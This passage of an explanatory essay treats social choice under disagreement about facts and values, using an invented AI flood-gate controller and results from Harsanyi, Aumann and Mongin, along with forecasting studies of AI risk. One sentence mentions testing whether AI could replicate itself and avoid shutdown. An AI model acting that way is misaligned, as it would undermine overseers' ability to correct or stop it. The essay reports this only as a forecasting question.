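# Aggregating the preferences of stakeholders who disagree about facts as well as values

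## What is the problem when parties disagree about facts as well as values?

Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of a group's members into one ranking that the group can act on. It belongs to welfare economics and to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and its classic results mostly concern people who want different things. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the founders took much for granted. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, on the limits of any method for combining rankings, applies most naturally to people who are certain what the options are and agree on how to describe them. Real groups are rarely in that position. Two towns, companies or governments may want different things from a project and also expect it to have different effects.

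Developers of AI systems run into the same difficulty. To improve a language model, they show people pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and train the model on the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that where those people really disagree, the training aggregates preferences, because it combines conflicting judgements into a single score. The usual method treats the conflict as noise around one shared opinion. It also doesn't record people's reasons. Someone may reject medical advice because she thinks it false, or because she thinks it true but dislikes its priorities, and her answer would be the same either way.

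### The flood gates

An invented example shows the problem. Two towns, West and East, lie on opposite banks of a river and must decide whether to let an AI system control the flood gates. In high water, the AI would release water that floods one of the banks. If the river is in state X, the release floods the east bank, leaving West 10 better off and East 20 worse off. In state Y, it floods the west bank, leaving East 10 better off and West 20 worse off. Keeping the gates under manual control gives each town 0. Nobody knows which state the river is in. West gives X a probability of 0.8, and East gives it 0.2.

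Each town is a *party*, meaning a person, firm or country with a say over what the AI does. A *state* is a way the facts might be. It determines what each choice leads to, and no party can choose it. The *outcome* is what happens, given the choice and the state. A *policy* is a rule for what the AI does after each possible history of observations and actions, for instance "if the gauge has risen for three hours and the lower gate is already open, open the upper one". Only the outcome in each state matters when comparing policies, so one can write even a very long policy as a list of outcomes, one per state. Manual control, the alternative here, has the same outcome in both states.

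A party's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the states, including how the world responds to the AI. Its *utility* for an outcome is a number expressing how much it values that outcome, regardless of the outcome's probability. The *expected utility* of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the outcome in that state. For the AI controller, West's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4, and East's is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 = −4 + 8 = 4.

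| | State X (east bank floods) | State Y (west bank floods) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| West's belief | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| East's belief | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| West's utility, AI control | +10 | −20 | +4 |
| East's utility, AI control | −20 | +10 | +4 |
| Either town's utility, manual control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both towns prefer the AI, and by the same margin.

The utilities are less arbitrary than they look, because they can be derived from choices. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the method in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. A person chooses between a middling result for certain and a gamble between the best and worst results, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. Those odds locate the middling result on her scale. West's utilities of +10, 0 and −20 mean that it is indifferent between manual control and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the good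 result and a one-third chance of the bad one. However, the method cannot supply a common unit. Doubling all of West's numbers would not change its choices, so adding West's 10 to East's −20 already involves a decision about how heavily each town counts.

Choices also reveal beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over such state-by-state lists obey seven axioms, then the agent behaves as if maximising expected utility, and exactly one set of probabilities fits the preferences. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, treats this split between probability and utility as a technical version of the everyday one between beliefs and desires. An outsider who has to judge between the towns must take their utilities as given, since a utility is neither correct nor incorrect. But West's 0.8 and East's 0.2 are claims about the same river,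 and a survey of the riverbed could provide evidence against one of them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists evaluate a policy *ex ante* by how it looks to each party before anyone knows the state, and *ex post* by how its outcome looks once everyone knows it. Ex ante, the AI controller is worth +4 to each town. Ex post, it is worth +10 to one town and −20 to the other, though nobody knows beforehand which town will lose.

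Each standpoint has its own form of the Pareto principle, the rule that a group should respect its members' unanimous preferences. Under the *ex ante Pareto principle*, the group should prefer one policy to another if every party does, each by its own beliefs and utilities. The ex post form applies only to preferences between outcomes within the same state. In the flood gates case, the ex ante principle favours the AI, but the ex post principle doesn't settle the choice because there is no state in which both towns like what the AI does.

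The economist John Harsanyi drew a surprisingly strong conclusion from the ex ante principle. In Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the options are lotteries: lists of possible outcomes with a stated probability for each, as at a roulette table. Alongside the parties stands a *social observer*, the economists' name for whoever ranks the options on the group's behalf, whether a person or an institution. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

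- every party ranks lotteries by expected utility;
- so does the observer;
- the observer's ranking respects the Pareto principle.

It follows that there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p, the observer's utility is

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where Uᵢ(p) is the expected utility of p for party i. The group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and the weights stay the same whatever lottery is on the table. They need not be equal, and nothing in the theorem says what they should be. Harsanyi's original version used only the part of the Pareto principle that deals with unanimous indifference, which leaves open the possibility of negative weights. Add the requirement that the observer side with any party who has a preference when nobody else objects, and one can choose all the weights to be positive.

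Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show, with almost no mathematics, why the numbers should be added rather than combined in some other way. In their example, Ann and Bob are to receive fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, but Ann also likes apples and Bob also likes strawberries. On a scale where a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0, Ann's utility for apples is *a* and Bob's utility for strawberries is *s*. The observer's scale runs from 0 (coconuts for both) to 1 (bananas for both). On that scale, a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has value *w*, and a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob has value *v*.

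One arrangement gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between the apple and a chance *a* of a banana with a coconut otherwise. Bob gets his coconut either way, so by the Pareto principle the observer is indifferent too, and the arrangement is worth *a* × *w*. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth *s* × *v*.

A fair coin could be used to hand out the fruit in two ways. In the first, heads gives both people the fruit they like (an apple for Ann, a strawberry for Bob) and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Each person has an even chance of the good fruit either way, so each is indifferent between the two, and the observer must be too. Half the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry must then equal half of *aw* plus half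 of *sv*, so the full value is *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum.

The argument assumes that everyone agrees on the coin's odds. If Bob thinks it lands heads four times in five, he sees a 0.8 chance of a strawberry in the first arrangement and a 0.2 chance in the second, so he is no longer indifferent and the argument fails. The observer must share the same odds too, because she used Ann's chance *a* unchanged when she valued the apple. Harsanyi's setting hides this assumption because the probabilities are part of the description of a lottery, so everyone uses the same ones. Economists call such cases *risk*, and reserve *uncertainty* for cases like a horse race, where people have to supply the probabilities themselves and usually supply different ones. The river is a case of uncertainty. In *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, their obituary of the economist and philosopher, Baccelli and Pivato (2020)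 recall his 1995 proof that Harsanyi's reasoning does not carry over to parties who each use their own probabilities.

An older dispute over the theorem is about whether it supports utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from gambles reflect attitudes to risk, which need not measure anyone's welfare. His objection concerns what the sum of utilities means, while differing beliefs raise the more basic question of whether the group can have a sum with fixed weights at all.

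In the flood gates example, suppose that both towns gave X a probability of 0.5 and that the observer weighted them equally. Each town would have an expected utility of −5 from the AI, for a total of −10. The observer would get the same total if she first added the towns' utilities within each state (10 − 20 in X, −20 + 10 in Y) and then averaged over the states. When the parties share the same beliefs, the order never matters, so Harsanyi's observer can respect both their ex ante preferences and the ex post outcomes.

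With the towns' real beliefs restored, each town's own average is 4, so adding these averages gives the observer +8 for the AI. If she instead adds the towns' values within each state first, she gets −10 in both X and Y, so her expected total is −10 whatever she believes about the river. These totals assume that the towns count equally. To make the total positive in even one state, she would have to weight one town more than twice as heavily as the other, which would make the total in the other state more negative than before.

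### Who has to decide

The same disagreement arises when an engineer tries to guarantee that the controller is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. A *world model* is a formal description, usually probabilistic, of how the AI's environment behaves, including how it responds to the AI. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes, or which probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that certifies that a policy meets the specification relative to the world model. Suppose the specification is that the probability of the AI flooding the west bank must be at most 0.25. The controller passes if the world model uses West's beliefs, which put the probability at 0.2, and fails if it uses East's, which put it at 0.8. The verifier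 is correct in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that collective deliberation should ideally settle the risk criteria in the specification, but their definition sets no such condition for the world model.

The towns have an apparent reason to sign, since each expects to gain 4 and neither is under pressure. But each wants the agreement because it expects the other to be flooded, so either might reasonably want to know what the other has seen in the river before signing.

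A neutral designer can know that one town will lose 20 and the other will gain 10 without knowing whether X or Y is true. Mongin's paper helps to separate two ways she might understand the towns' agreement. She might see it as a decision, and on a common democratic view, others should carry out what the people concerned decide unanimously because it is theirs to decide. Or she might see it as a preference, which the Pareto principle requires her to share. Mongin denies that she must share it when the parties agree only for opposite reasons. She might therefore think the towns are entitled to order the controller and still think it is a bad one. This leaves open whether she should build it if both towns order it.

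## Will the parties agree about the facts once they share their evidence?

West gives state X a probability of 0.8 and East gives it 0.2, and nothing so far explains the gap. Perhaps each town has seen something in the river that the other hasn't, and talking might bring their probabilities together. If they came to share a single belief, they would be back in Harsanyi's setting, where adding up utilities with fixed weights causes no trouble.

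### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about when two parties must agree on the probability of an event. It applies to Bayesians, who revise their probabilities by the rules of probability theory whenever they learn something. A party's *prior* is the probability it holds before seeing any evidence, and its *posterior* is the one it holds afterwards. Two parties have a *common prior* if they would hold the same probabilities given the same information. A fact is *common knowledge* between them if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann showed that if two Bayesians have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal.

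Suppose both towns start with a probability of 0.5 for X. Each owns a gauge that identifies the state correctly four times in five, and the two gauges err independently. West's gauge indicates X, so West moves to 0.8. East's indicates Y, so East moves to 0.2. Each town then announces its probability, from which the other can infer its gauge reading. Because the gauges are equally reliable and their readings conflict, the readings cancel out. Both towns return to 0.5, where the AI controller is worth −5 to each of them, so neither wants it any more.

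The general proof starts with the set M of situations that remain possible given everything that is common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that West's posterior is *w*, then West would hold *w* whatever private evidence it had seen within M. Averaging over all that possible evidence shows that the prior probability of X given M is also *w*. The same averaging for East gives *e*. Since West and East share the same prior and the same M, *w* equals *e*. If their priors differ, the averages can differ too, and the proof fails. It also fails without common knowledge, as it would have before the announcements, when East could not tell whether West's posterior was 0.8 or 0.2.

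Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" (reproduced on Econlib). West doesn't need to see East's gauge if it knows East's number.

### How the conversation goes

Under Aumann's theorem, two parties' posteriors must be equal once they are common knowledge, but the theorem does not describe how they become common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studied a procedure in which the parties take turns announcing their current probability and revise it after each announcement. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe the earlier result as a proof that such exchanges always end, and end in agreement.

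The exchange can look like a stalemate before the parties agree. For any number *n*, the 1982 paper shows how to construct a case in which each party repeats its own probability, different from the other's, for *n* − 1 steps, and then they suddenly agree. In a small case of this kind, the riverbed has nine equally likely configurations, and state X holds in configurations 1, 5 and 9. West knows from its survey only whether the true configuration is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. East knows from its own only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. The true configuration is 1.

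| Announcement | Probability of X | Configurations that both towns can now rule out |
|---|---|---|
| West | 1/3 | none |
| East | 1/4 | 9 |
| West | 1/3 | 7 and 8 |
| East | 1/4 | 5 and 6 |
| West | 1/3 | 4 |
| East | 1/3 | (agreement) |

East's first answer rules out configuration 9, because East would have been certain of X there. West's second answer then rules out 7 and 8, because if West had learnt "7, 8 or 9", its probability of X would have fallen to zero once 9 was ruled out. Each repeated answer therefore gives new information, even though the towns appear to be refusing to change their minds.

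Parties can agree on a probability without sharing the evidence behind it. Suppose that X holds exactly when the two gauges match, and that each gauge is independently equally likely to show high or low. Each town sees only its own gauge, learns nothing about X and says 0.5. They agree at once, although comparing the two readings would settle whether X holds. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their procedure takes the parties in a single step to the probability they would have reached by exchanging their information. A later theorem in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition, "rectangle substitutes", under which any procedure that brings two parties to agree also makes them accurate. Roughly, one party's information must become less useful the more the other already knows. The matching gauges violate this condition, since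 each reading is useless without the other. Two towns, or a developer and a regulator, are therefore better off exchanging their logs than only their probabilities.

### Why an acceptance is also evidence

The towns can learn each other's evidence without discussing the river. Suppose they have the original gauges and the common prior of 0.5, and each town either signs the contract for the AI controller or doesn't. West would want the controller only if its gauge indicated X, since otherwise it would give X a probability of 0.2 and expect to lose 14. East would want it only if its gauge indicated Y. So if East signs, West can infer that East's gauge indicated Y, which returns West's probability of X to 0.5 and gives it an expected loss of 5. If West anticipates this, it won't sign.

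Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved the general result. Risk-averse traders start from an arrangement that is Pareto-optimal by their priors, meaning that no change would benefit one trader without hurting another. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone, they will not make it. Otherwise, a plan to trade in exactly those circumstances would have been an improvement by their priors, so the starting arrangement could not have been Pareto-optimal. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* compares this with an older version that assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best reply to everyone else's. Milgrom and Stokey assumed common knowledge instead.

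The no-trade theorem's condition on the starting arrangement may not hold for the flood gates. If the towns' probabilities were already 0.8 and 0.2 before either looked at a gauge, then manual control was never Pareto-optimal by their own priors, because both expected to gain 4 from the AI. In that case the theorem does not rule out the contract. It excludes only deals that arise purely from new private information, and this one arises from different priors.

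### Do rational parties need a common prior?

The answer now depends on whether the towns disagree because of their evidence or because of their priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that utilities are personal but have been so reluctant to accept personal probabilities. Savage's axioms derive both utilities and probabilities from one party's choices, and they don't constrain how West's probabilities relate to East's. Two parties can therefore satisfy every axiom and still have different priors, so a common prior has to be justified on other grounds.

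Some people argue for assuming a common prior because without one a theorist can explain anything. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting this argument, and a calculation with the gauges shows why. In his lecture slides *Trade and Information*, Morris distinguishes a common prior from a weaker assumption, "concordant beliefs", under which the parties agree only on how likely each signal is in each state. The towns could start at 0.8 and 0.2 and agree that a gauge is right four times in five. One shared reading of Y then takes West from 0.8 to 0.5 and East from 0.2 to about 0.06. Four such readings take both below 0.02. A theorist can therefore make quite definite predictions when priors differ, and enough evidence that both towns read in the same way makes their starting points almost irrelevant. But if West is sure that the gauge is broken, so that its readings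 are equally likely in either state, no number of them will change its belief.

Hanson defends the opposite position in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, though he agrees that the case for or against reasonable disagreement depends on this assumption. The most interesting argument for his position concerns where priors come from. If West learnt that its 0.8 was an accident of upbringing with no connection to the river, it would have little reason to prefer that number to East's. This seems right, and it should make West less confident. But it doesn't settle what West should believe instead, and the towns may also disagree about whose upbringing taught them more about rivers.

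### The cost of talking

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two parties who share a prior can approximately agree about a single quantity without an impossibly long exchange. To come within ε of each other, with high probability, about the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1, they need to exchange on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much they know. For a tolerance of 0.05 that means some constant multiple of 400 bits, and halving the tolerance quadruples the figure. The paper also extends the bound to three or more parties, and shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate the procedure so well that nobody who examined their knowledge and the transcript could tell them from perfect Bayesians.

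A policy for an AI system depends on much more than a single quantity. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the analysis to humans and AI systems, with several agents who must reach approximate agreement on several tasks. For agents with limited computing power, the communication required grows exponentially with the size of the task space, the number of agents and the number of tasks. Even unlimited computing power doesn't avoid exponential communication when the task space itself grows exponentially with the length of the input, which is common in practice. For the flood controller, thirty hourly readings, each either rising or falling, already allow more than a billion histories. The towns can agree on the probability of X in an afternoon, but they can't discuss what the river will do after every history on which the policy might act.

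These results also assume honesty. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that whatever prevents parties from sharing data may also prevent their honest probabilities from becoming common knowledge. In a negotiation, they may have reason to mislead each other. East will sign only if it thinks the probability of X is below one in three. If West is convinced of X and doesn't expect to change its mind, it does best to withhold its evidence for X.

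### What happened when people argued about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert and public predictions, has tested how much discussion reduces disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree, that the institute ran through April and May 2023. It picked eleven "skeptics", who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and eleven "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. The concerned group were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

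The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum, and had a call every two weeks with a member of the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Together with the researchers, they produced about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, short-term questions whose answers would change their minds.

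| Probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI soon after GPT-4 came out. Among the skeptics, some raised their forecasts and nearly as many lowered them.

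Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the remaining gap. Misunderstanding was not a good explanation, since each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. The camps also did not differ mainly in their short-term expectations. The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

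The two camps' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the skeptics, 88% for the concerned). The skeptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. This gap reflected different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

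Both camps examined the same arguments but disagreed about how strongly such arguments count as evidence, so they lacked even concordant beliefs. A highly informative crux for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds. This suggests that participants, like Aumann's parties, treated opinions as evidence, at least the opinions of people whose reasoning they already trusted.

The study had 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how often discussion works in general. For comparison, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

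Track records also don't show which camp to defer to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in the institute's earlier, larger 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate.

More recent surveys give mixed results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, nine months after first answering the same question. The gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, probably because both groups had watched the same nine months of AI development. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The median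 superforecaster expected AI to manage software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success, in 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. In the institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters agreed that a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 is more likely than not.

Medians hide the differences within a group. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all their questions, disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Measuring more is not enough either, because people can disagree about how to interpret the results. Such disagreement led METR (2025) to run a pilot survey with the institute on what hypothetical test results would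 imply for the pace of AI progress.

### When to assume that disagreement will last

Assuming lasting disagreement is a mistake if one party holds evidence that the others lack. If a developer has unpublished test results that a regulator hasn't seen, the developer should share them before a policy is designed around their differing beliefs, even if the regulator has to pay for them. The assumption is also a poor one for questions that events will soon settle. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. A new model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

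The assumption is much more reasonable when the parties have already shared their evidence, still interpret it differently, and must choose a policy before events can show which reading is right. Long-run risk from AI fits this description well. A pooling formula could still combine 0.12% and 20% into one estimate, but neither camp would believe it.

The parties' beliefs can still change. The towns at 0.8 and 0.2 both moved when they saw the same reading, and the skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their forecasts. A reasonable model therefore gives the parties different priors and lets each of them update on evidence that emerges as the AI operates.

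## Does it count when parties agree for opposite reasons?

West and East may share everything they know about the river and still disagree about it. Both would then still want the AI controller, because each expects the water to go over the other's bank. If the towns count equally, the AI leaves them 10 worse off in total than manual control does, whichever state the river is in. No single probability for state X could lead both towns to sign, because West would want the AI only if that probability were above two-thirds, and East only if it were below one-third.

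Mongin called it *spurious unanimity* when parties agree on a choice only because their differences in belief and in value cancel out. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*, gives the example of two confident sides that agree to go to war.

### Duels and voting rules

The best-known example is the duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). Two gentlemen agree to fight, though either can back down. Each rates winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each puts his chance at 85% or more, and so expects to gain at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. Their estimates add up to at least 170%, so they cannot both be right. If they had similar beliefs, at least one of them would back down.

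Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify a duel by pointing out that both gentlemen agreed to it, not that anyone should ban duels. They find the Pareto principle more convincing when the parties have the same beliefs or the same tastes.

They also credit an earlier case to Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 imagined a panel of experts, each supplying probabilities and utilities. Every expert may prefer option *a*, even though their average probabilities and average utilities together favour *b*. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide. The towns fit this pattern, since their average probability for X is 0.5 and their average utility for the AI is −5 in either state. But Raiffa's experts are advising on someone else's decision, so going against their unanimous advice doesn't wrong them. The gentlemen and the towns are choosing for themselves, so their agreement is harder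 to set aside.

Parties can also disagree about what the other parties want. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a group voting on an amendment. Some members favour it and believe that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with them. The rest oppose it and believe the same about their own side. Both camps support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, because each expects to get its way. Suppose five of nine voters are in favour. The amendment falls one vote short of the six it needs, so its supporters lose under a rule they backed. Its opponents win, although they also overestimated their numbers. Parties who can't agree on what an AI system should do may instead agree on a procedure for deciding, and that agreement can also rest on conflicting beliefs about what the others want.

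### Mongin's argument

Mongin assumes that every party is rational and can state reasons that meet the standards of decision theory. The problem comes from how those reasons differ across the group.

He begins by asking why a unanimous preference should bind an observer at all. A shared taste isn't enough, because liking reading more than gymnastics doesn't show that libraries deserve more money, even if everyone feels the same way. Welfare is a better candidate, because if an option would make everyone better off, that is a serious reason to choose it. But people can prefer what is worse for them, like a smoker who would be better off quitting, so a unanimous preference for an option doesn't guarantee that everyone gains from it.

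The rest of the argument depends on three claims. An observer who ranks one option above another must have reasons for doing so. The fact that people prefer the option is not itself such a reason. And the observer may not add reasons of her own, because the Pareto principle is supposed to be individualistic, meaning that she can use only the parties' preferences and their reasons for them. She must therefore rely on the parties' reasons. She can adopt those reasons if they agree, but if they conflict, she needs a rule for choosing between them, and the Pareto principle doesn't contain one.

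In the river example, West wants the AI because West thinks X is likely and would welcome a flood on the east bank. East disagrees on both points. If the designer adopted both West's probabilities and West's utilities, or both of East's, she would favour the AI, but she would be taking one town's side, and the other town's agreement would play no part in her reasoning. If she combined West's probabilities with East's utilities, she would value the AI at −14. Mongin concludes only that the towns' agreement commits her neither to favouring the AI nor to opposing it.

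Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect goods and people to pour in and sweep away a way of life they dislike. The others expect only a little extra traffic, which will make life more convenient without harming the traditions they love. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is eager to build it. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't base its case for funding on this agreement.

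The most disputable of the three claims is that a preference is never a reason in itself. What people want for their own lives seems to give others some reason to go along with it, even if the others don't know why they want it. Mongin's example of the reader suggests that this reason can be weak, but not that it is always absent. If the designer gives the towns' wishes some weight of their own, their agreement still counts when the unanimity is spurious, though for less.

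Such agreements are also easy to construct. Mongin shows that if two parties satisfy Savage's axioms, have different beliefs and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many cases in which they spuriously agree. The difference in belief can be tiny. Suppose that West gives X a probability of 0.60, East gives it 0.56, and both expect a spinner unrelated to the river to land on green 86% of the time. One policy floods the east bank if the river is in X and the spinner lands on green, and otherwise floods the west bank. A second policy swaps the banks. West gives "X and green" a probability of 0.516, and East gives it 0.482. Under the first policy, each town thinks the other is slightly more likely to be flooded, so both prefer it to the second. An AI policy can depend on thousands of observations, so there are many ways for agreements like this one to arise.

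### Why uncertainty matters

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when the facts are certain. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the destruction but not the comfort, because they think comfortable people make political demands. The "sentimentalists" want the comfort and regret the destruction. Each group thinks its gain outweighs its loss, so both support the bridge. Mongin says the observer need not support it.

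This extension is much less convincing, because many ordinary compromises have the same structure. A union may sign a wage agreement for the pay, for example, and the employer for the hours. Neither side relies on a forecast that the other rejects, and both can still be satisfied when the agreement takes effect. In the river case, everybody knows in advance that one of the towns will want to switch the AI off once they learn the state.

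In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012), Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use a related idea to argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. They propose that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, you should rank them that way now. In their example, two children will go blind unless a stranger gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one child with excellent sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one severely impaired. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so it is better under the ex ante principle. But the stranger cares especially about whoever ends up worst off, and she would choose the first medicine if she knew which child the second would leave severely impaired. Since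 this is true whichever child it is, their proposal implies that she should choose the first medicine without knowing.

In that example, everyone agrees on the odds, and the argument works only for an observer who gives extra weight to the worse off. Someone who added the utilities would choose the second medicine, which totals 1.65 against 1.6. The flood gates example requires no special concern for the worse off. A designer who adds the towns' utilities gets −10 for the AI in both states, so she already knows that she would prefer manual control with full information. This gives her a reason to prefer it now, which Mongin's argument does not. But if she counted West more than twice as much as East, she would prefer the AI in X and manual control in Y, and the principle would not apply.

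Some philosophers have defended the ex ante principle by denying that uncertainty is ever fully resolved. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe such an argument by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse. They hold that calling an outcome final is only a convention, because a closer look would reveal further uncertainty. "The east bank floods" covers many possible harvests and repair bills, so East's −20 is itself an average that depends on East's beliefs. Mongin thought this a powerful criticism of economists who reject the Pareto principle before the state is known and accept it afterwards. The argument also implies that the designer can rely on her −10 only if the towns agree about what a flood does.

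### When nobody can tell who is wrong

One common objection to agreement based on differing beliefs is that the difference reveals a mistake. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept voluntary trade based on different tastes because tastes can't be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs may indicate that at least one party is mistaken. But it is often impossible to say which one. If the river turned out to be in state Y, that wouldn't prove that West had been wrong to give X a probability of 0.8. If rational parties can start from different priors, perhaps neither town has made a mistake. This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't answer Mongin, who needs only that the reasons conflict, or Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, whose principle doesn't require anyone to be wrong.

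A related worry is that a planner will substitute her own beliefs for everyone else's. Darrell Duffie raises it in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs* (2014), where he asks whether society should stop a trade because it considers one trader's beliefs accurate and the other's incorrect, and whether rules should discourage people from betting against the prevailing opinion.

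The designer in the original flood gates example doesn't face this problem, because the total is −10 whatever she believes. But suppose a wall on the east bank reduces East's loss in X from 20 to 5. West still expects to gain 4, and East now expects to gain 7. The unanimity is still spurious, since West wants the AI only if the probability of X is above two-thirds and East only if it is below two-thirds. The total is now +5 in X and −10 in Y, so the designer would choose the AI using West's probabilities and manual control using East's. She can no longer reject the AI without judging how likely X is, so the worry about planners is justified here.

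### Beliefs and tastes can look the same

Duffie also asks why policy should treat beliefs differently from tastes, when both are part of a person's preferences. His argument uses *state-dependent utility*, in which the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. Any party's choices then fit more than one combination of belief and utility. East's choices, for instance, fit a description in which it shares West's beliefs:

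| | State X | State Y | Expected utility of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| East as described so far: probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| East as described so far: utility | −20 | +10 | +4 |
| East with West's beliefs: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| East with West's beliefs: utility | −5 | +40 | +4 |

East's new utilities are the old ones divided by four in X and multiplied by four in Y. This exactly offsets the change in probabilities, so East would make the same choice between any two policies under either description. But under the second description, the towns agree about the river and the AI's total is +5 in X and +20 in Y, so there is no longer any evidence that their unanimity was spurious. Savage's proof that only one set of probabilities fits a party's choices assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

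This is a serious problem for anyone who infers the parties' reasons from their choices alone, such as a developer who trains an AI on pairwise comparisons of its responses. It is less serious for Mongin, who requires the observer to know the parties' reasons. The observer can ask East whether a flood would really hurt it only a quarter as much in X, and look at the damage to its fields.

### Can a regulator draw the line?

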